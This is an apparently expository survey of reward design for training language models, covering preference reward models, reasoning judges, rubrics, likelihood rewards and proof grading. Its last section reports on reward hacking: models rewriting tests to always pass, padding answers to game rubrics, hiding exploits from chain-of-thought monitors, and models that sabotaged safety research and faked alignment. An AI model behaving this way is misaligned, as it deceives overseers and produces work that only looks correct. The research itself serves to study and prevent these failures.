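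They attribute the pattern to primacy bias, a tendency to keep relying on what a network learned first. They demonstrated it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, some much rarer than others in its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning reduced this network's coverage, but didn't reduce the coverage of a network that started from random parameters. In language models, reinforcement learning changes the parameters so little that a linear approximation around the base model closely predicts the trained model's outputs, which isn't true after fine-tuning on worked solutions. On this account, training mostly reuses features from pretraining. Problems that need different features take much longer to learn, and learning them disrupts what the model already does well. This would also explain why ProRL found gains in areas where the base model was weak and had little to forget.

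### How a first success arises

A problem can stay unsolved for many training steps and then suddenly become solvable. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked in the failed attempts for signs that a first success was near. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and compared failures on problems it soon solved with failures on problems it didn't.

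The difference was that the model was less certain how to begin its response on problems it was about to solve. This uncertainty was measured as the number of next tokens the model was effectively choosing between, averaged over the first fifth of the response and divided by the average over the whole response. If the model chooses between about three tokens at the start and 1.5 overall, the ratio is 2. A high ratio suggests that the model is still trying different approaches, while a low one suggests that it has settled on an approach that fails.

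Many of these first successes may be luck. In one continuation of the training, about 120 problems went from no success in 64 attempts to at least one, but about 116 went from at least one success to none. Chance alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses if many problems had pass rates of around 1%. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark meant to test whether training takes a model beyond what its base model can do, the counts were less even, with 12 problems gained and about 5 lost.

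Zhu and colleagues used the ratio in a training method called Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO). When a group contains a success, NAPO works like GRPO. When every attempt fails, it scales their ratios to run from 0 to 1 and uses the negative of the result as the advantage. Failures with ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2 would get advantages of 0, −0.3 and −1, so the most promising failures are penalised most. The reasoning is that where the model was undecided, making one choice less likely shifts a lot of probability to the alternatives, whereas a confident failure is hard to change.

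The table gives pass@256 on four tests:

| Test | Base model (%) | GRPO (%) | NAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8 | 33.7 | 35.9 |

Giving every failure the same small penalty worked less well than NAPO, so the ranking seems to help. But NAPO beat the base model on only two of the four tests, by two problems out of 30 on the 2024 AIME and four on the 2025 AIME. It still scored below the base model on Math-Beyond. Results with a Llama model were mixed.

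Such comparisons can also easily give opposite results in different studies. Chen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both tested the same base model on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, with 256 attempts. The base model solved 16 in Chen's study and 12 in Zhu's, while the version trained with GRPO solved 14 in both. GRPO therefore appears to reduce the model's abilities in Chen's study and extend them in Zhu's. A likely cause is that the studies sampled responses and extracted answers differently. Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, which raised the base model's scores.

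### How far the results carry

Most of these experiments trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer for a few hundred steps. Such short training favours sharpening, because a model can quickly become more consistent but may need a long time to learn to do something it almost never does.

The starting model also strongly affects which problems improve with training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, most of them from independent groups, on problems that the base model solved in no more than about 10% of attempts. Versions of the same base model largely agreed on which problems improved, even with different training methods, but the gains had a correlation of only 0.25 between the two base models. A result from one or two small models may therefore not hold for others. The base model's pass rate was a poor guide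 to which problems would improve, so some rare successes are evidently much easier to build on than others. The study can't show whether training extends abilities, because it left out problems that the base model had never solved.

Larger models may behave differently. In Yang's comparison, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach than any smaller one, though part of the difference came from the format of their answers. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model without human-written solutions. They describe an early discovery phase, which expanded the range of problems the model could solve, followed by a long phase of sharpening within that range. If this is typical, comparing only the beginning and end of training could miss the discovery phase. But they also say that the early phase unlocks dormant pathways,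 which the other side of the dispute could call sharpening.

AI systems have now proved mathematical conjectures that were open for decades, but a proof that is new to mathematicians may still be one the base model could have found. Testing this would require giving the base model the same tools and a very large number of attempts, and the companies have released neither the base models nor the details of the training. The ability could have come from reinforcement learning, better pretraining, fine-tuning on another model's solutions, or a search through many attempts while the system worked on the problem.

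## Rewards for work that has no answer key

A proof in ordinary language has no final number to match, and Lean can check it only after someone has translated it into Lean's formal language. Summaries, stories and explanations are even harder for a program to check. To train on such work, developers replace the verifier with a judgement based on people's preferences, another model's assessment or a sample answer.

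### Reward models trained on comparisons

The oldest of these methods starts with people. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt, such as a request to explain opportunity cost, and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each response a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

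This is the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If explanation A scores 2.0 and explanation B scores 0.5, the model predicts that people choose A 82% of the time. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more.

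Only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the loss, so adding 100 to all of them would leave it unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means that people would probably choose an explanation over one that scored 0.5, but the explanation may still be wrong or poor. GRPO can still use these scores because it subtracts the group's mean, and they are fine-grained enough to rank any set of attempts. But the labels record only which explanation people chose, not how strongly they preferred it, so a large difference can mean that one explanation is much better or that nearly everyone finds it slightly better.

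The criterion is whatever the labellers preferred, which is a weak guide when they can't spot a mistake in a long derivation. A standard reward model also has to predict their choice without writing any reasoning. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based matcher can't reliably check. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 35.2% on five competitions before training and 29.8%, 36.0% or 36.1% afterwards, depending on the reward model. The 36.0% came from the model that topped a public ranking of reward models, so a high rank did not make it useful for training here. Long training against a reward model can also raise the score it gives without improving the work.

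### A reasoning model as the judge

A language model can instead reason about a response before scoring it. Prompting an existing model can produce such a judge, but reinforcement learning can improve it. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds judging tasks with known correct verdicts, so a program can reward the judge for a correct verdict even when no program could check the response itself. The judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers for comparison, and re-evaluate whether a response was correct.

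Aggarwal and colleagues apply this recipe in a method called RLLM, which trains the judge on the policy's own writing:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem.
2. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labels each response correct or incorrect.
3. The judge, Qwen3-32B, trains with GRPO on a balanced set of 18,774 examples. It earns 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. The policy trains with the judge's scores as its reward.

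The table compares judges that saw no reference answer while training the policy:

| Source of the reward | Average on five competitions (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Best reward model without reasoning | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy's own starting model | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's responses | 40.4 |
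| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's responses | 43.4 |

Training the judge helped only when the training responses came from the policy it would later grade. When they came from Qwen3-8B, the judge's verdicts on similar responses improved, but the policy did worse than with the untrained judge. Training on the policy's own responses gained only 1.5 points, so the result needs to be replicated. The advantage of a capable reasoning judge over the reward models is much larger.

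Reasoning judges are useful even when a reference answer exists. On the same hard-to-match problems, training with a rule-based matcher gave 35.7%, while using a trained judge that could see the reference answer gave 43.2%.

For open-ended requests, Aggarwal and colleagues had the judge compare responses in pairs, in both orders, and averaged each response's scores. This gives a finer signal but takes more computation, since eight rollouts make 28 pairs. The advantage over ordinary reward models was less consistent on these requests. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own copies, the policy did better on difficult requests than when it was trained with either of two reward models, but training with one of those reward models produced better creative writing (15.8% of comparisons won, against 14.7%). GPT models decided the comparisons, so the results measure agreement with another judge and not directly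 with people.

### Scoring a checklist

A rubric breaks a vague judgement into smaller ones. For the explanation of opportunity cost, it might ask whether the response

- defines opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative given up;
- gives a correct example;
- distinguishes it from the money spent; and
- stays under 200 words.

A judge marks each item separately, and the reward is the share of items satisfied. With four items, attempts that satisfy one, two and three earn 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the reward required all four, these attempts would all earn 0, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from.

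Averaging also reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has ten items and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time, independently. A perfect response would pass all ten checks only 60% of the time, but its average score would usually be close to 0.95. But *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that partial credit can reward incomplete responses. An explanation that gets everything right except the definition would score 0.75, even though it would teach a student the wrong idea. Giving the definition more weight would help, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

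*Soft-SVeRL* tested checklist rewards on instructions that a program could also check, so progress could be measured independently. Training on a learned judge's marks raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by up to 11.1 points. The results depended on the quality of both the judge and the checklist. When the policy marked its own work, its marks became too high, and training needed an explicit correction to stay stable.

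Whoever writes the rubric chooses the criteria, so a quality that nobody listed is not rewarded. Aggarwal and colleagues regard rubrics as a special case of a reasoning judge, which can work out suitable criteria itself. A written rubric has the advantage that people can inspect and correct it before training starts.

### The probability of a reference answer

Many questions in law, medicine or engineering come with a good answer that a program can't reliably match. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, use such answers without a judge. In their method, VeriFree, the policy writes a chain of thought z for the question x. The training software then appends the reference answer a* and calculates how probable the policy makes it:

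r = π_θ(a* | x, z)

If the policy would write exactly this answer 30% of the time after its reasoning, the reward is 0.3. Sampling an answer and checking for an exact match would also give 0.3 on average, but each reward would be either 0 or 1. Using the probability directly removes the noise from sampling the answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can make it very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger, even though that token may have been unlikely only because the policy would have used a synonym. The mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, so RLPR uses the mean as the answer's score. It also subtracts the score the answer gets with no reasoning, so that the policy is rewarded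 only for what its reasoning adds.

Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. The model's average on seven tests rose from 40.9% to 53.6%. It averaged 49.4% with VeriFree, 52.0% with a method that uses a specially trained judge, and 52.6% with a rule-based verifier. With Llama-3.1-8B, RLPR also scored higher than the rule-based verifier, at 42.3% compared with 38.5%.

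Using an answer's probability as the reward is harder when the answer is long. If every token of a 500-token proof has probability 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of about 10^−23. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.91, the proof becomes about 250 times as likely, but the reward is still effectively zero. The logarithm of the probability rises from −52.7 to −47.2, a difference that training can use.

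*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters each. On mathematics problems with short answers, all of them did about as well as a pass-or-fail reward when the model always chose the most probable token. On written proofs, the models learned almost nothing from the plain probability reward. The log-probability reward made the reference proofs more likely, but no more than ordinary fine-tuning on those proofs without any reasoning.

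Training with a reward meant to improve reasoning about proofs nearly eliminated the chain of thought. Llama's shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. In the untrained models, shorter chains tended to make the reference proof more probable, which probably started the decline. Measures that kept the chains long made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with a related reward did beat fine-tuning after training about ten times as long, so more computation might solve the problem.

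These rewards may also undervalue good reasoning that differs from the reference answer. For example, reasoning that leads to a valid proof by induction may receive a low reward if the reference proof works by contradiction. The method can't be used at all if nobody has written a reference answer.

### A checkable game about quality

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replace the question of how good a response is with one that a program can check. In their game, SpyRL, five copies of a model summarise the same report, but one copy receives a version with 20% of the text hidden. The copies then read all five summaries and vote on which writer had the incomplete report. The software can check every vote because it hid the text. Writers lose reward when others vote against them, which should encourage complete and convincing summaries.

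Only the voters' reward is verifiable. If two writers both saw the full report, their rewards differ only because some voters wrongly suspected one of them. The method therefore still relies on a model's judgement of quality, although the verifiable votes train that judgement.

Training on the game seems to work for writing. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories and placed the trained Qwen3-4B's above the original model's on 80% of prompts from one collection and 85% from another. GPT-4o judged the trained model's stories about equal to those of a policy trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores, which had cost about $900 in judging fees. Skills did not always carry over from one task to another. After training on the mathematics version of the game, the model won only 40.9% of creative-writing comparisons with the original model.

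### Proofs in ordinary language

Proofs are a good test of trained judges because no program can check them directly, yet experts largely agree on which are correct. Trained judges have also had their strongest results so far on proofs.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and three former medallists graded its proofs.

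OpenAI disclosed little about the reward. Alexander Wei, one of the three researchers, wrote in a thread quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that progress on proofs required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". His colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that the team had worked on grading outputs that aren't single answers. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team used general-purpose reinforcement learning instead of formal verification tools. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, describes "very little IMO-specific work" in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

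These statements don't cover what graded the proofs during training, what scale it used, or how OpenAI kept the grades reliable, so other developers can't learn from them which reward to use. The result is still good evidence that training without a formal checker can produce olympiad proofs. It doesn't show that the approach works as well for writing that people judge less consistently, and Wei said that readers would disagree more about poetry.

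#### DeepSeekMath-V2

Four months later, DeepSeek published a detailed method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 17,503 problems that call for proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0.

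They then trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to read a proof without a reference solution, list its faults and give a score. The judge's reward was

1 − |judge's score − experts' score|

provided that its report followed the required format. This reward had a loophole, because a judge could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore graded some of the judge's reports as well, and the team used those grades to train a reviewer model. The reviewer checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the judge's reward by the reviewer's grade raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, by the reviewer's own measure, without making the scores less accurate.

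The policy had a related weakness. When it assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the judge easily found faults. So the team made it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the policy's own score) × (reviewer's grade for the self-assessment)

The table gives the reward when the format is right and the reviewer's grade is 1:

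| Judge's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The policy gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for leaving it out, and a higher reward again for fixing the flaw before it finishes. The self-assessment also gives some signal on problems the policy can't solve, because a failed proof scores higher with an accurate self-assessment than with an overconfident one. That signal teaches the policy to recognise bad proofs, but doesn't show it how to write good ones.

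As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so Shao and colleagues alternate between training the judge and training the policy. New proofs need new labels, and the team gradually automated the labelling. The judge writes many independent reports on a proof, and each report of a fault is reviewed several times. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets a score of 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

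Repeated checking can make a mediocre judge much more thorough. If one report has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 64 independent reports all miss it is less than one in a million. But the reports come from the same model, so if that model can't recognise a flaw at all, 64 reports are no better than one.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the selected proofs, so these results don't depend on the trained judge being right.

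#### MaxProof

In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how the AI company MiniMax trained its M3 model on proofs. They built the judge that scored the proofs to avoid false positives, after an earlier run with a single judge had gone badly. When another judge checked 30 proofs that had received perfect scores in that run, it found only 17% fully correct.

The new grader works in four stages:

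1. Simple rules give a score of 0 to empty, repetitive or overlong proofs.
2. A model removes standard headings and stock openings, so that they can't influence the score.
3. Three judges score the proof from 0 to 7. Two use a rubric based on a reference solution, and one looks for errors without a rubric.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

Suppose each judge gives full marks to 90% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones, and the judges make mistakes independently. The table shows the effect of requiring all three to agree when 5% of the policy's proofs are correct:

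| Grader | Correct proofs with full marks | Flawed proofs with full marks | Share of full marks that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| Lowest of three | 73% | 0.8% | 83% |

The panel rejects more of the correct proofs, but most of the proofs it rewards fully are now correct. Real judges share some weaknesses, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. The 0–7 scale allows partial credit, and training skips any group of proofs whose scores are nearly equal, because those gaps are more likely to be noise than real differences in quality.

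With a single attempt at each problem, M3 scored 27 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 26 on the 2026 USAMO, the United States olympiad. The MaxProof search raised these scores to 35 and 36, so the extra 8 and 10 points measure the effect of the search, not of training on the new reward. In the search, M3 writes 32 proofs, checks each four times and keeps the lowest score. It then repairs or rewrites promising proofs for up to ten rounds and compares the best four in pairs.

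Experts found that every submitted proof with a score of 7 was complete and correct. Choosing among imperfect proofs was less reliable. On one USAMO problem, the final comparison picked a proof worth 2 points when the search had already found one worth 6. Chen and colleagues observe that M3's proofs often work through every case at length, which they attribute to a reward that favours whatever is easiest to defend.

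Two of the three judges in M3's training need a reference solution, so they only work on solved problems. DeepSeek's judge doesn't need one, so a developer could use it on an open problem. It is uncertain how reliable its verdicts would be there, because the experts' labels came from competition mathematics. Neither model solved the sixth problem of the 2025 IMO, and OpenAI's model didn't attempt it.

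### Whether a judge can train a model stronger than itself

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Someone who can't work out the sides of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24 can still confirm that 6 and 4 fit, and a reader can follow a proof they couldn't have discovered. A judge's scores could therefore train a policy to solve problems the judge can't solve, as long as the judge can tell good attempts from bad ones.

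Wang and colleagues write that an approximate evaluator caps the policy at the evaluator's competence. This is plausible only if competence means the ability to judge the task rather than to do it. In Rad and colleagues' theory of random evaluator errors, the policy keeps improving as long as the evaluator accepts correct rollouts more often than wrong ones. But a policy stalls or gets worse when it finds a kind of mistake that the evaluator consistently accepts.

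The most direct evidence comes from Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B judged a policy that started as a copy of itself. The policy's score on competition problems rose from 35.2% to 38.8%, so it surpassed the model that had graded it. A larger gap in ability between judge and policy clearly helped, since the 32-billion-parameter judges in the table produced gains of 5.2 to 8.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the small judge. But the paper's conclusion that a large gap is essential is too strong, because the policy improved without one. Training the small judge on its own responses brought no further improvement (37.8%), and Llama-3.1-8B, a larger but weaker judge, produced almost no gain.

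Improvement under a model's own judgement may also be a form of sharpening. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Huang and colleagues that self-rewarding can only concentrate a model on what it already covers. DeepSeekMath-V2 goes beyond pure self-judgement, because mathematicians supplied the original standard and repeated checking made the judge more thorough. Its team still had to train models to find faults, because models trained only on final answers often accepted flawed proofs.

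The advantage of checking is smallest on problems the policy rarely solves, where progress would be most valuable. If the policy's pass rate falls from 5% to 0.1% and the three judges in the earlier example stay equally accurate, only about 8% of the proofs with full marks would be correct. For most proofs with full marks to be correct, a judge's false-positive rate has to fall along with the pass rate, but flaws are usually harder to find on harder problems.

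## When the score rises and the work does not improve

Training reinforces a wrongly rewarded rollout just as it reinforces a deserving one. Random grading errors do limited harm because the policy can't repeat them. But if the policy can trigger an error again, the behavior that triggers it keeps earning reward and becomes more frequent. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to plan it, because training can reinforce the behavior once sampling has produced it by chance a few times.

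### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a policy writes programs, and in one rollout out of 1,000 the program exits before the tests run, which the grader counts as a pass. The other 999 rollouts are honest attempts with pass rate p. The exploit earns 1 every time, while an honest attempt earns p on average. In a simplified version of the policy gradient, each update multiplies the odds of exploiting by

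e^(η(1 − p))

where η sets the size of the update. The table uses η = 0.1 and assumes that the policy's honest skill stays the same:

| Honest pass rate | Exploits as a share of rewarded rollouts at the start | Updates until half of all rollouts are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 691 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 138 |
| 2% | 5% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 69 |

At a pass rate of 2%, exploits earn more total reward than honest solutions after 31 updates, when exploits still make up only about 2% of rollouts.

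In a real run, the policy also gets better at solving problems honestly, so the outcome depends on whether honest skill or exploitation grows faster. On an easy problem, the exploit has little advantage and the policy has plenty of honest successes to learn from. On a hard problem, honest successes are rare, and if the policy never solves the problem honestly, training reinforces only the exploits.

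### Learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a policy against those smaller models. In every case the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

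They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β determines how soon the gains turn into losses. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, or about 150 responses. By d = 4, the gain has fallen to zero. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the distance d at which it occurs.

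Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimize more.

Noise alone can't easily explain the fall in quality. If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, half of any gain in the score would be real, and quality would never decline. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes a model judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Bias covers whatever the judge consistently overrates, such as long answers, and reward hacking is training that increases this bias.

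Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a fixed set of comparisons can achieve. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is here the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. A curve of this form fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. With p = 1 and no limit on drift, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the bound by only 21%.

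### Judges and rubrics

Reasoning judges with checklists have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each item of a rubric. Three stronger models marked the same responses, but their marks were not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the items GPT-4o-mini had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In a typical error, GPT-4o-mini credited a response that contained only one of the two things an item required. In other cases, it credited a claim that the response never stated.

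Accurate marking doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. In a medical run with a much better judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Completeness had risen by 1.07 on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding.

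*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger reversal with Qwen3-4B on medical questions. The model's score on the usual rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

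The paper attributes this to adding up the points for each item. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about emergency care, and it is far easier to produce. The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than a paraphrase did. In writing tasks, however, the same kind of training improved the held-out score by 16 points.

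### Plausible but empty steps

Scoring each step gives a policy more ways to earn undeserved reward. Suppose a process reward model gives each of the four steps in an honest solution 0.7. If the reward is the average score, adding four correct restatements of the question, each scored at 1.0, raises it from 0.7 to 0.85. If the reward is the sum, it rises from 2.8 to 6.8. Multiplying the scores instead favours short solutions, so a single vague step scored at 0.9 would beat the honest solution, which would score 0.24. The policy trained with VPPO exploited step scores in a similar way by splitting its work into tiny steps.

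A scorer can be very accurate on existing solutions and still fail as a reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic puzzles and found that a simple probe of its internal activations could identify correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's output to the reward, performance collapsed. The probe scored whole solutions, not steps, but a process reward model faces the same difficulty because its accuracy is measured on solutions written before the policy was trained to raise its score.

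### Exploiting the tests

In programming tasks, the policy can sometimes edit its own grader. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small example in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can change both the file for its answer and the file containing the test, and the reward depends on the test as the model leaves it. Each answer is also checked separately against the original puzzle, so the cheating can be counted exactly.

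Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed its test, as STaR would, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most probable token. It replaced the test with one that always passes. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same examples but almost never cheated, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

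Cheating also replaced correct solutions that some models had been producing. It carried over to other programming tasks, where models wrote code that worked only for the visible tests.

### When the reward looks at the reasoning

A chain of thought can reveal an exploit that is not visible in the finished program. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, in almost every setting tested, a monitor that read the reasoning detected misbehaviour and other properties much better than one that read only actions and outputs. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training therefore seems an obvious step.

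The penalty depends only on what the model writes. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.05 on average, and a monitor subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. An exploit that the model openly describes earns 0, while one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training then favours hiding the exploit over giving it up. To hide it, the model must be able to carry out the exploit without writing about it, which is harder when the exploit takes many steps to work out.

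According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can produce reasoning that contains bad behaviour the monitor can't detect. They recommended applying such monitors only to outputs. On this view, a reward that ignores the reasoning doesn't train the model to disguise it.

Later work supports the warning but shows that leaving the reasoning out of the reward is only a partial safeguard. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which penalising bad outputs can still affect the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both.

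Outcome rewards don't ensure that the reasoning matters to the answer, either. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each point and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. By this measure, the importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of 40 tasks during training with outcome rewards. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where the reasoning was unimportant after training, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so the model probably hadn't needed to reason on those tasks.

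Other measurements are mixed:

- OpenAI found that its monitors did about as well throughout two of its large reinforcement learning runs, with some improvement early on. It warns that much larger runs could behave differently.
- Anthropic tested how often an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a faithful account of its reasoning. Outcome-based training helped at first, but the score levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.
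- *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1 and R1-Zero often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a perfectly coherent answer. Claude models were more legible.

Companies have also rewarded reasoning text by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how some graders at OpenAI could see the chains of thought they were meant to ignore. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. At Anthropic, a similar mistake exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models. OpenAI found no measurable effect on its graders' scores or on how well monitors worked. The reviewer regards this as moderately strong evidence that little harm was done, but notes that if a model had mentioned misaligned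 goals in one rollout in a thousand and been marked down for it, training could have suppressed those mentions without changing any of OpenAI's measurements.

Rewarding the reasoning isn't always harmful, because the effect depends on what the reward measures. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that influenced the answer and made it clear to an outside reader, both properties improved at no cost in accuracy. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. They compare the output's probability after its own chain with its average probability after all the chains sampled for that prompt:

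reward = log P(output | its own chain) − log(average P(output | each chain))

The result is divided by the output's length. If a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is about 0.83. If its probability is 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because the chain contains nothing specific to that output. A further penalty discourages the model from giving old phrases new, private meanings.

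They applied this to a model that had learned to hide its exploits from a monitor. The share of exploits the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the detection rate to only 3.9%. The monitor still missed most exploits, so avoiding this kind of damage is safer than relying on repairing it.

### From exploiting tests to other misbehaviour

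In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit programming tests also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

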